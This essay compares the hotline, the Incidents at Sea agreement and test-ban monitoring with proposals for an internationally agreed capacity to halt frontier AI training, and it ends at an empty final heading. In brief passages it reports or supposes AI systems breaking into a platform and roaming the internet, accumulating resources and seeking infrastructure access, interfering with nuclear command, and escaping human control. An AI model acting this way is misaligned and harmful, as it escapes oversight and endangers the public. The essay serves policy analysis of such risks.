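# The Moscow–Washington hotline, the Incidents at Sea agreement and test-ban monitoring as precedents for an AI halt

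## Three Cold War arrangements and the proposed AI halt

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set up several arrangements to lower the risk of a war neither wanted, while still competing with each other. Three of these are now cited in a debate about artificial intelligence (AI): the Moscow–Washington hotline, which opened in 1963; the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA); and the monitoring of nuclear tests. Some people who want the world to be able to stop the most advanced AI development cite them as evidence that the United States and China could build the means for a stop now, as rivals, and decide later whether to use it. Others think the precedents justify little more than regular talks, or that warships and bombs differ too much from computer chips for the precedents to justify anything.

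The debate centers on standby arrangements, which are links, rules or technical systems that rivals set up before they need them. Some of the three Cold War cases fit this description better than others.

### The hotline, INCSEA and test-ban monitoring

The hotline is a dedicated link for written messages between the two governments. It grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012). The United States proposed a direct line that December, and the two sides signed an agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963. Steven Miller, writing for the Stanley Center (2020), describes it as the first exception to a stalemate in Cold War arms control. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), hosted online by the Federation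 of American Scientists (FAS), each government ran its own end, had to keep it working continuously and had to deliver any message promptly to its head of government. The main American terminal was in the Pentagon, where military teams worked eight-hour shifts; civilians staffed the Soviet one. Both governments chose teleprinters rather than telephones because text gave leaders time to read and think before they replied, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. They enciphered the traffic on a commercially available Norwegian machine, so neither had to reveal its own codes to the other.

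The Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA) sets rules for American and Soviet (now Russian) warships and military aircraft that meet outside territorial waters. In the late 1960s, ships of the two navies bumped each other and aircraft made threatening passes. Washington proposed talks in 1968 and Moscow accepted in 1970. Naval staffs then settled the text in two nine-day sessions, away from political publicity, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The US Navy secretary and the commander of the Soviet navy signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972, and it took effect the same day, as the U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* records. The navies run the agreement themselves, passing complaints through naval attachés and meeting once a year to review incidents. FAS classes it as a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between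 rivals without limiting their weapons.

Test-ban monitoring means detecting nuclear explosions from a distance. Both superpowers did this with their own instruments during the Cold War, and soon after it ended a global network followed under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996 but is still not in force. All 44 states listed in its annex must ratify it first, and nine have yet to do so, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. Verification, or checking that parties keep the agreement, rests largely on this network, called the International Monitoring System. It is planned to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, with the stations detecting tremors, sound waves in water and air, and radioactive particles and gases. A Preparatory Commission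 of the signatory states, with a technical secretariat in Vienna, builds the network and operates it provisionally. The commission is usually called the CTBTO, as is the permanent organisation that will replace it if the treaty takes effect. By the end of 2025, 293 of the 321 stations had met the commission's technical standards, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

### Training runs, compute and FLOP

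An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how a computer turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers start with weights that produce nonsense, then have computers process enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve the results. A training run is the computation that produces a model or improves it further. Later rounds of adjustment are called post-training, and running the finished model for users is called inference.

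All of this happens mainly on specialised chips in data centres. Researchers call the processing power of these chips *compute*, and they measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it performs. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten thousand chips running continuously at that speed for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A hundred thousand of them would reach the same total in ten days. A rule that forbade any run above a certain FLOP total, called a compute threshold, would therefore limit the size of the run but not how many chips a developer uses or for how long.

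Proposals for restricting AI tend to start with compute because advanced training needs many chips, few firms can make them, and large numbers of them are hard to hide and easy to count. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a threshold that covers every dangerous training run in one year may miss some a few years later.

### What an Off Switch is

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed the AI halt that this comparison is meant to support. MIRI thinks AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, defines an Off Switch as the "technical, legal, and institutional infrastructure" for shutting down sufficiently dangerous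 AI projects worldwide if someone with the authority to decide judges it necessary. The technical part would locate chips, monitor their use and disable them. Laws would give officials the power to order a shutdown, and institutions would decide who gives the order and on what evidence.

A halt uses that machinery to stop the training of the most capable AI systems in a coordinated and enforced way, for a time or until conditions are met. Barnett and Scher's version is broader, since it covers the deployment of dangerous systems as well as their training and might last for decades. They divide it into an emergency response to any immediate danger, a short-term pause of months to years, and a long-term moratorium. (A moratorium is generally a declared suspension of an activity, often without a treaty and open to reversal.) A demand for an immediate pause is different, because developers would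 have to stop now, with whatever means of checking and enforcement exist.

Barnett and Scher write that building the capacity "does not entail shutting down immediately", and that a country could help to build an Off Switch and never vote to use it. The name can mislead. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, MIRI's Malo Bourgon had to explain to a Canadian parliamentary committee that an off-switch would not mean the end of all AI development, and he told the members that "branding is hard". The option also appeals to some people who build frontier models, the most capable systems of their day. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, agreed with MIRI that the ability to slow or stop development ought to exist (Clark 2025).

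Still, the switch's proponents hope it will be used. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI calls a global halt the only sufficient response to the danger and recommends starting with the Off Switch if a halt is not yet politically feasible. A government that opposes a halt therefore has some reason to scrutinize the preparations.

An Off Switch also differs from the "kill switches" that companies sell. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from the software firm MuleSoft that lets a customer cut off its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, by blocking the credentials they rely on. This stops one company's software but gives neither Washington nor Beijing any control over a training run in the other country. A 2024 proposal from the Center for New American Security, also in the Axios article, is closer to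 an Off Switch. It calls for chips that will not run without a valid licence. An Off Switch might include such chips, along with an agreement on who issues the licences.

No detailed design for an Off Switch exists. Barnett and Scher list the design among the most important open questions, and they do not decide whether the United States, the UN Security Council or some coalition of states should control it. They also warn that no historical analogy is perfect. Their own examples, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, are both prohibitions. The hotline, INCSEA and the test-ban network are relevant to an earlier step, when rivals build machinery without having agreed to give anything up.

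### Four functions

An arrangement for a halt would have to pass messages between governments, govern the parties' conduct while they go on competing, watch what they do, and stop a prohibited activity. The Cold War record looks quite different for each of these four functions. The table lists each function with its precedent, and most of the AI measures in the last column come from *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025).

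| Function | Precedent | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Passing messages | The hotline | A staffed link for urgent messages about AI incidents |
| Governing conduct | INCSEA | Agreed limits on particular acts, such as releasing the weights of a dangerous model |
| Watching | Test-ban monitoring: the superpowers' own instruments during the Cold War, and later the International Monitoring System as well | Records of chip shipments; inspections of data centres |
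| Stopping | None | Legal power to order a shutdown; chips or data centres that officials can disable |

The divisions are rough. INCSEA has its own channel for messages, through the attachés, and the test-ban treaty contains a prohibition as well as a monitoring system. But that prohibition is not yet in force, and the staff in Vienna can detect an explosion but not prevent one. Germany's delegates have called the network "the smoke detector", according to Reaching Critical Will's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, and the comparison fits this limit too, though they may not have intended it to.

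Cold War governments commanded their own warships and owned their own test sites, so a leader could stop a naval operation or a nuclear test by ordering it. But private companies own many of the chips that train frontier models, so halting AI training is a matter of domestic law as well as diplomacy.

The technologies for an AI version are also at different stages of development. Barnett and colleagues judged in 2025 that there was no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or restricting computation at the level of a whole data centre. They gave location tracking built into chips, and hardware that would enforce limits on its own use, their lowest rating, which is for methods without a working prototype.

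### Which of them stood by

Of the three arrangements, the hotline best fits the ordinary meaning of standby, something unused until needed. When the United States proposed the link in 1962, it wanted to reserve the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Keeping the idle line ready took constant work. Operators tested it every day from August 1963, and The Independent's *Hello?* describes round-the-clock staffing and hourly tests more recently. The U.S. Army's *Maintaining the 'Hotline'* gives an availability requirement of 99.99% for the family of leadership links the Army maintains, which allows less than an hour of failure a year.

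INCSEA applied to every encounter between the two fleets from the day it was signed, and a captain who signalled a turn to a Soviet destroyer was using it as part of routine work. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) requires US commanders to report a suspected breach promptly and send a full written account within 15 working days. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) shows that the two navies were still holding their yearly review in July 2019. INCSEA could be called a standby arrangement only in the sense that its rules were in place before the next near-collision.

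The test-ban network's stations collect data all the time, although the treaty they are meant to verify has not entered into force. Only on-site inspection, the visit that would follow a suspicious signal, is strictly on standby. Inspectors have been training for years but have no power to inspect until then, and the commission scheduled a full field exercise in Namibia for 2026, its first since 2014.

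The phrase "before they need it" also does not quite describe the hotline or INCSEA. The hotline followed a crisis in which slow messages had alarmed both governments, and INCSEA followed years of dangerous encounters at sea. In both cases the rivals had already felt the need for an arrangement and were preparing for the next time they would need one. MIRI asks governments to prepare for a danger they have not yet faced in full.

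An Off Switch would require daily monitoring of chips and a power to shut them down that normally went unused. A shutdown would be much harder to rehearse than the hotline, whose operators could check every key on the machine by sending the "quick brown fox" sentence. Officials could practise on a single data centre, but a full test would interrupt the business of every company concerned.

### Where the views divide

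It is disputed whether governments use a channel once they have it. Washington and Moscow used the hotline almost two dozen times during the Six-Day War of June 1967, according to the Arms Control Association, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Role of Crisis Communications in the Russo-Ukrainian War* finds no public sign of its use over Ukraine. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a link for AI incidents, and it is also unclear whether they will use it.

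INCSEA leaves open whether rules of conduct bind anyone who would rather break them. US Navy secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. But captains on both sides risked losing their ships and crews in a collision, while an AI company that breaks an agreed rule may see no comparable danger to itself.

Supporters of an Off Switch can fairly point out that the Vienna network has operated for decades without the test-ban treaty entering into force. But the signatories had agreed the full text of a ban before the commission began work, so they knew what the sensors were for. The United States and China have no such text for AI.

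Barnett and Scher argue that the ability to stop should be "uncontroversial" even among people who disagree about whether to stop. The hotline offers some support for this, since it went from American proposal to signature in about six months. But it required the parties to give up almost no secrecy or strength, and Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" while hoping wider measures would follow. Inspectors in data centres would learn much more about a rival than hotline operators did, so governments may bargain over inspections as they would over a halt itself.

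The remaining disagreement is technical. Instruments in other countries can record the seismic waves from an underground nuclear explosion. A training run, however, takes place in data centers whose chips also serve ordinary customers, and Barnett and Scher concede that inspectors may struggle to tell dangerous work from harmless. If inspectors did identify a forbidden run, someone with authority over the data center would still have to stop it.

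## The case for building halt capacity on these precedents

The argument from Cold War precedents to an Off Switch has four steps. Each of the supporters discussed below makes only part of it.

1. Deep hostility did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from making such arrangements. They agreed on the hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and they signed INCSEA while Moscow was arming North Vietnam against American forces. This is a historical claim.
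2. Preparing gives up little. The hotline and INCSEA took no weapons from either side, which is a historical claim. A country that helps to build an Off Switch would also keep its freedom to refuse a halt, which is a claim about AI.
3. Having the means ready shortens the time between an alarm and action. History can show whether the hotline did this for messages. Whether chip registers and shutdown powers would do it for a halt is a question about AI.
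4. Governments can support the preparations without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. This is a claim about AI, though the record can show whether earlier rivals agreed about a danger before they cooperated against it.

If all four hold, Washington and Beijing can start building the means for a halt before either has decided that it wants one.

The claim about hostility is the easiest to support, but test-ban monitoring adds little to it because neither superpower needed the other's permission to use its own instruments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) offers a better third case, in which the United States shared information about permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised arming of a nuclear weapon. No state gains when a rival loses control of such a weapon, and the paper applies the same reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more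 capable than any human. That is a good reason to share safety methods with a rival, but it does not show that the rival would accept limits.

The claim about time covers two delays. The first is the time leaders need to find out what is happening. American and Chinese security experts warned in September 2026 that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Either government could then have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A link between the capitals would help leaders find out sooner.

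The other delay is the time it takes to carry out a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, gives governments 120 days to find and register every sizeable cluster of AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect that chips that can securely report on their own use will take another two to five years to develop. A phone call does not shorten either period, but governments that started early would have much of the work done before the alarm.

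Waiting could also make halt capacity harder to build. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 of the same chips in four years. They think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. Barnett and colleagues conclude that international tracking of AI hardware should begin soon, because a halt may otherwise be difficult even when governments want one.

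The claim that nobody has to agree about the danger is weaker. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that states accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which they might otherwise have thought too costly or intrusive, because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. States may not need such a shared fear to set up a message link, but they may need it to admit foreign inspectors to data centres. Barnett and Scher seem aware of this difficulty, since they write that an Off Switch does not require everyone to share one assessment of the risks but also call broad support among decision-makers the hardest hurdle and ask how to create a common understanding of the danger.

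### Ruhl's hotline and notice of training runs

Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks at the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, makes the most direct use of the Cold War record. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Lawfare, 2024), he draws one proposal from the 1963 hotline agreement and another from the 1971 accidents agreement, which covered nuclear accidents and warnings of planned missile launches.

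He proposes a channel for AI incidents modelled on the hotline, either a new line or an explicit agreement to discuss such incidents on existing ones. It would cover both civilian and military systems. In one of his scenarios, an American autonomous craft loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that whatever the craft does next is unintended. In another, China learns that an AI system from a laboratory in a third country has begun accumulating resources on stock markets and seeking access to critical infrastructure. The two governments might have only minutes to act together.

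The 1971 agreement is his model for an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement". Each country would notify the other of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI, much as the superpowers warned each other of missile launches.

Ruhl thinks telling a rival about civilian training runs is politically possible because it avoids delicate subjects such as export controls on chips, and because people on both sides have praised similar measures. The US National Security Commission on AI suggested an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on INCSEA, and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has cited INCSEA as a model for managing competition with the United States in general. But neither endorsed telling a rival about training runs, which is Ruhl's own extension and would reveal more.

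He also admits that governments classify most crisis messages, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a hotline made a difference, and that China has ignored crisis lines in the past. He treats China's record as a reason to work harder on building the habit of using them.

The idea of a link has since gained support. The September 2026 expert proposals included a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans for an incident line shortly before that month's summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. However, none of the measures in Ruhl's article would let either country stop a training run. China would learn that a large American run was about to start but would gain no right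 to object.

### MIRI's capacity to stop

Barnett and Scher of MIRI ask governments to "preserve the option to halt", a power that Ruhl leaves out. They also raise the possibility of a minimum version that works only inside the United States. They base their case mainly on their view of the danger and on the time that preparation takes, not on the hotline or INCSEA.

MIRI prefers a full halt to smaller steps that would only keep the option of a shutdown open. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an early version of the draft treaty, considers such steps in a note but says "We don't recommend that course of action," on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. This version appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

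In the later version of the draft, Scher and colleagues offer a hypothetical path from small steps to a full treaty. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. Next they would set up secure channels between senior officials, notify each other of major training runs, and exchange confidential yearly reports on powerful systems, including where their data centres are. They would wait until after these steps to test ways of verifying how chips are used and to negotiate limits on training.

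Both of Ruhl's proposals fall within the second of these stages, so he and MIRI could support the same measures for some time. The claim that preparing gives up little is most believable during that period. It becomes harder to defend once inspectors start testing their methods inside working data centres. The full treaty would mean giving up a great deal, including, according to Scher and colleagues, the American lead in AI.

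### Scher's more modest use of history

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, draws a weaker conclusion from history than the four-step argument or Ruhl's article. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI, he cited the US–Soviet arms agreements, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol. He told his audience to conclude only that the measures in the treaty "have been done before to some extent". He was answering people who think that regulating AI development is a crazy idea, and he said the examples do not show it would be easy.

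He then listed differences that weaken his case, including that AI is privately owned, that more powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous, and that the world does not yet see AI as dangerous in the way it sees chemical weapons. More money is also at stake. Scher compared the market for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricted, about $10 billion, with the $4 trillion stock market value of the chipmaker Nvidia. Those figures measure different things, and he put the real gap between the industries at something like thirtyfold.

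If he is right about the danger, a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its makers along with everyone else, whereas a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over opponents. This difference supports his case, but governments would have to believe in the danger before they acted differently, so a shared view of the risk matters here too.

### What the draft treaty takes from earlier agreements

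Scher and colleagues use precedent in this limited way. After each of the fifteen articles in their draft, they name earlier agreements or laws that contained something similar. The table lists some of them.

| Part of the draft | Precedent | What the draft takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | NPT | A warning of common danger, with a promise to share safe uses |
| Limits on training | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | A numerical cap |
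| Register of chips | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922; START I, 1991 | Inventories of what each party holds, and where |
| Monitoring of chip factories | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Continuous watch at the gates of former missile plants |
| Inspections on demand | Chemical Weapons Convention | Any party's right to request a visit to a suspected site |
| Force as a last resort | UN Charter; strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, 2025 | Action against a state that will not stop |

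The 1974 test-ban treaty capped underground American and Soviet nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which made it harder to develop larger warheads. In their draft, Scher and colleagues cap the size of training runs for a comparable reason, since larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. They also hope a cap would keep developers from accidentally crossing a dangerous level of ability, a benefit they acknowledge has no parallel in nuclear testing.

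The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. The authors take from it the idea of fitting a ban to what the parties can detect. Governments might likewise register the largest data centres first and smaller ones later, though the authors warn that a slow start would give states more time to hide chips.

The 1996 CTBT is one of several sources for a rule that no party may interfere with another's satellites and sensors. The authors do not cite the Vienna network in any of these three places, although it is the part of the test bans closest to a standby arrangement.

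The precedents solve some practical problems. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. The same arrangement might work for chip factories.

Other terms in the authors' draft treaty go further than past agreements. For example, a country that withdrew would have to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters, and the authors say they did not readily find a precedent for this rule. The draft also combines burdens that older treaties imposed only a few at a time, so precedents for each part do not amount to a precedent for the whole. Finke suggests that governments may trust terms that have worked before, but he ranks precedent last among four qualities they would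 want in the conditions for relaxing limits on AI.

### Why security officials might support an Off Switch

Barnett and Scher, who address their agenda partly to the US national security community, argue that the machinery for a halt would also help against terrorism, the spread of dangerous capabilities and unauthorised use. This argument may persuade the most people inside governments, and it does not depend on the Cold War or on fear of superintelligence. A register of chips can reveal smuggling. Strong security around model weights makes them harder for a foreign intelligence service to steal, and tests of new models can show which ones would help someone build a biological weapon.

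Barnett and colleagues support this with a comparison of five plans for restricting AI. In one of them, Superintelligence Strategy, states would hold each other back by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, which involves no trust between rivals. All five need substantial control over chips, through tracking, monitoring of data centres or limits on manufacturing. An official could therefore pay for much of the equipment they share without choosing among them.

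Recent incidents have strengthened the domestic case for halt capacity. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), on US congressman Ted Lieu's website, describes OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and roamed the internet for four days. In a statement on Trump's support for an AI kill switch, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI policy organisation, called for shutdown controls in chips and said it had built a prototype.

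These are reasons for a government to control the systems on its own territory. They don't by themselves favour sharing that control with a rival, and some are reasons against it. An American official who wants to track chips to keep them from China is unlikely to want to show China the register. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that much of the work that would help an Off Switch would also help a US national project to build superintelligence first, which they consider extremely dangerous. Officials could build most of the systems needed for a halt for security reasons, then use them in a race to superintelligence.

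## The case that the precedents support only talks, or nothing

Many specialists on US–China relations want the two governments to talk about AI but not about a halt. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) say that the two countries are not ready to slow down but have plenty to talk about. Others doubt that even crisis links help these two rivals much, or reject any shared limit because the United States is ahead. Some campaigners object from the opposite side because they want a halt now and fear that preparing for one will take its place.

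### Technical exchange without bargaining

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the dialogue should stay an exchange of technical best practice. Experts from government agencies in both countries would meet often to compare how they test models and how they reduce a short list of dangers: AI that helps with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither government would make its own precautions depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against aiming for a treaty or even shared norms, though they allow that red lines might come up later, once some trust has returned.

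MacCarthy and Schonander reject some fairly moderate proposals as too ambitious for the next round of talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the governments could draw red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep chip export controls off the agenda, which would make it awkward to discuss a shared chip register.

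Some proponents of this view take as their model a 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. They say each leader already favoured that restraint for his own reasons, and diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce it.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whose idea of "parallel" action MacCarthy and Schonander adopt, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that bargaining might do harm. Making AI safe is a difficult and changing problem, he says, so a government that took it up only as a concession would do it half-heartedly. This is a serious difficulty for a halt, because each government would have to enforce it on its own companies, and a reluctant one could enforce it badly.

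Sheehan thinks talks can still achieve something without trust. If neither government knows what the other is doing about safety, each will assume the worst and race harder. American officials cannot take a Chinese promise at face value, but a long technical conversation tends to reveal whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. Sheehan also thinks some knowledge is worth giving to an adversary, and gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable.

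The Cold War record fits this position quite well, though MacCarthy and Schonander do not mention the hotline, INCSEA or test-ban monitoring. The hotline and INCSEA helped both sides and required neither to give up weapons, so they are poor evidence that rivals will make sacrifices. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, draws on the history of such measures to assess the dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September. She classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, since they restrain neither country's AI and include no verification or enforcement. Castro (2025), in *China US can compete and cooperate on AI*, uses American and Soviet work on nuclear safety as his precedent, which went ahead without shared laws. He adds, in China Daily, that a major AI accident could bring sweeping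 restrictions on both countries, so each has a selfish reason to help the other avoid one.

The Institute for Security and Technology also stresses regular contact. After the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, Kelly and colleagues published a response calling in its title for "a habit of talking". Earlier in the year, Kelly and Beall wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* that common cause on AI risks was a strategic choice and "not a concession". Neither statement rules out later limits. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes experts who likewise saw room to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite American accusations that China steals AI technology.

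In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose an AI dialogue modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 arrangement for regular talks between the American and Chinese militaries. The two sides would agree on what counts as an incident, share information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren want the dialogue in place before a crisis, so they accept the case for setting up communication in advance, if not a halt.

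The talks-only position has two weaknesses. It underrates INCSEA, which the two navies negotiated and which placed duties on every captain, so the record supports at least some reciprocal rules. It also assumes that governments will have time to develop verification later. If they spent three years building trust before starting work on chips that can report on their own use, the chips would be ready in five to eight years, rather than the two to five that Scher and colleagues estimate. Sheehan concedes that his approach may prove insufficient and that governments would then need to adapt quickly, which they could do only if someone had already done the work that takes years.

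### Seatbelts for speeders

Freeman and McFarland (2026), like other experts, think Beijing sees American proposals for hotlines and codes of conduct as seatbelts that may make a driver feel safe enough to drive faster. Their paper, *Seatbelts for Speeders*, is about military crises, not AI.

China wants American ships and aircraft to stop operating near its coast. A code for safe encounters implies that those operations are normal and makes them less risky, so the United States can continue them with more confidence. A Chinese official who wants them to end therefore has a reason to leave them dangerous. Freeman and McFarland also report that Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, and that a quick reassuring call might lose them that chance. They think this reasoning helps explain why Beijing has so often left American crisis calls unanswered.

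Unequal power makes the problem worse. Hu Bo of Peking University contends that the United States and China lack the military balance that the United States and the Soviet Union had. The economist Thomas Schelling described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" between the superpowers. If each side thinks the other may strike first, each is tempted to strike before that happens, which makes both more fearful. Both therefore benefit from a way to reassure each other. A weaker state may prefer secrecy, because its rival could use information about its forces to target them. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University writes that Beijing puts its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance and is highly secretive.

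Much of this carries over to AI. Sheehan notes that American export controls leave Chinese researchers with far less computing power. A shared chip register would show Washington how large that gap was and where chips were getting past its controls. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

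The objection also applies to Ruhl's scenario of the stray American craft in the South China Sea, in which a quick message over the hotline prevents a misunderstanding. A Chinese planner might see the hotline as a way for the United States to keep sending swarms there.

A halt would be different, because it would end the dangerous activity instead of making it safer to continue. But an Off Switch that nobody has yet used could still embolden companies and governments to train riskier systems, because they would believe they could stop in time.

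The argument from unequal power is less convincing as history. In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and the two still agreed on a hotline because each could do the other terrible damage. Advanced AI might create a similar shared danger if a system that escaped human control threatened everyone, whichever country built it. In its account of the September summit, which Lonergan quotes, the Chinese government affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control", but it can affirm this without agreeing to inspections.

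Freeman and McFarland disagree with the conclusion they attribute to Beijing. They would keep negotiating crisis links but expect less of them in a crisis, and they recommend quiet, regular meetings like those the Eisenhower administration held with China in the 1950s. They also like Ruhl's suggestion of a text link that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. Chinese officials below the top leadership have little authority to answer a foreign government, so acknowledging a message would be easier for them than replying.

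### The price of a shared limit for the leader

On 19 November 2026 Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed regulation meant to "control and stifle" AI, which he calls super intelligence, and would not allow it. He called this "robust regulation" according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), but "globalist" regulation according to Anadolu's Turkish-language report *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). An enforced halt agreed with China would fit both descriptions, while strict domestic rules would fit the first but perhaps not the second.

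Trump also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and that he was proud that his country led the world in the technology. At the same gathering, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump's government does restrict AI computing when the restriction falls on China. Days before the gathering, it had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

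These remarks are more assertion than argument. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, gave reasons for a similar wariness to Semafor after the May summit. He saw more competition than cooperation, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner, and thought even a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. The writer Scott Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought* (2023) that a long pause gives rivals such as China time to catch up.

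Suppose American developers are nine months ahead, and both countries agree to train nothing more powerful than the best American model of that day. Chinese developers, improving at their usual pace, would reach the cap in nine months. The American lead would then be gone, and China would have given up nothing up to that point. If the agreement later collapsed, the two countries would start level, or China would start ahead if it had secretly trained past the cap. Freezing each country at its current level would preserve the American lead, but China would have little reason to sign.

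This is a strong objection to a halt, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead under their treaty. The objection's weight depends on how valuable that lead is. A nine-month lead might bring a decisive military advantage if American developers can control the systems they build, but if they can't, it would mean they lose control first. People who disagree about whether developers can control these systems will therefore disagree about how much the United States would give up by halting, even when they accept the same figures.

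A government can also value its lead and still accept some limits. McGuire wants tighter export controls to keep the largest possible lead over China, but he also favours some constraints on both countries. A lead can allow a short pause. In the example above, the United States could pause alone for up to nine months before China caught up. Alexander discusses a pause of this kind, timed for just before dangerous AI arrives.

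Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, writes in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that he worked hard to keep the American lead and that intense competition is why diplomacy is essential. He answers Blumenthal's doubts about talking but doesn't address the case against limits.

The leading country would give up less by preparing for a halt than by halting. A shutdown power that worked only inside the United States, the minimum version that Barnett and Scher raise, would reveal nothing to China. But once that power existed, other governments and American voters could press Washington to use it, so a president who never wants a halt may prefer not to have it.

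### Preparing in place of stopping

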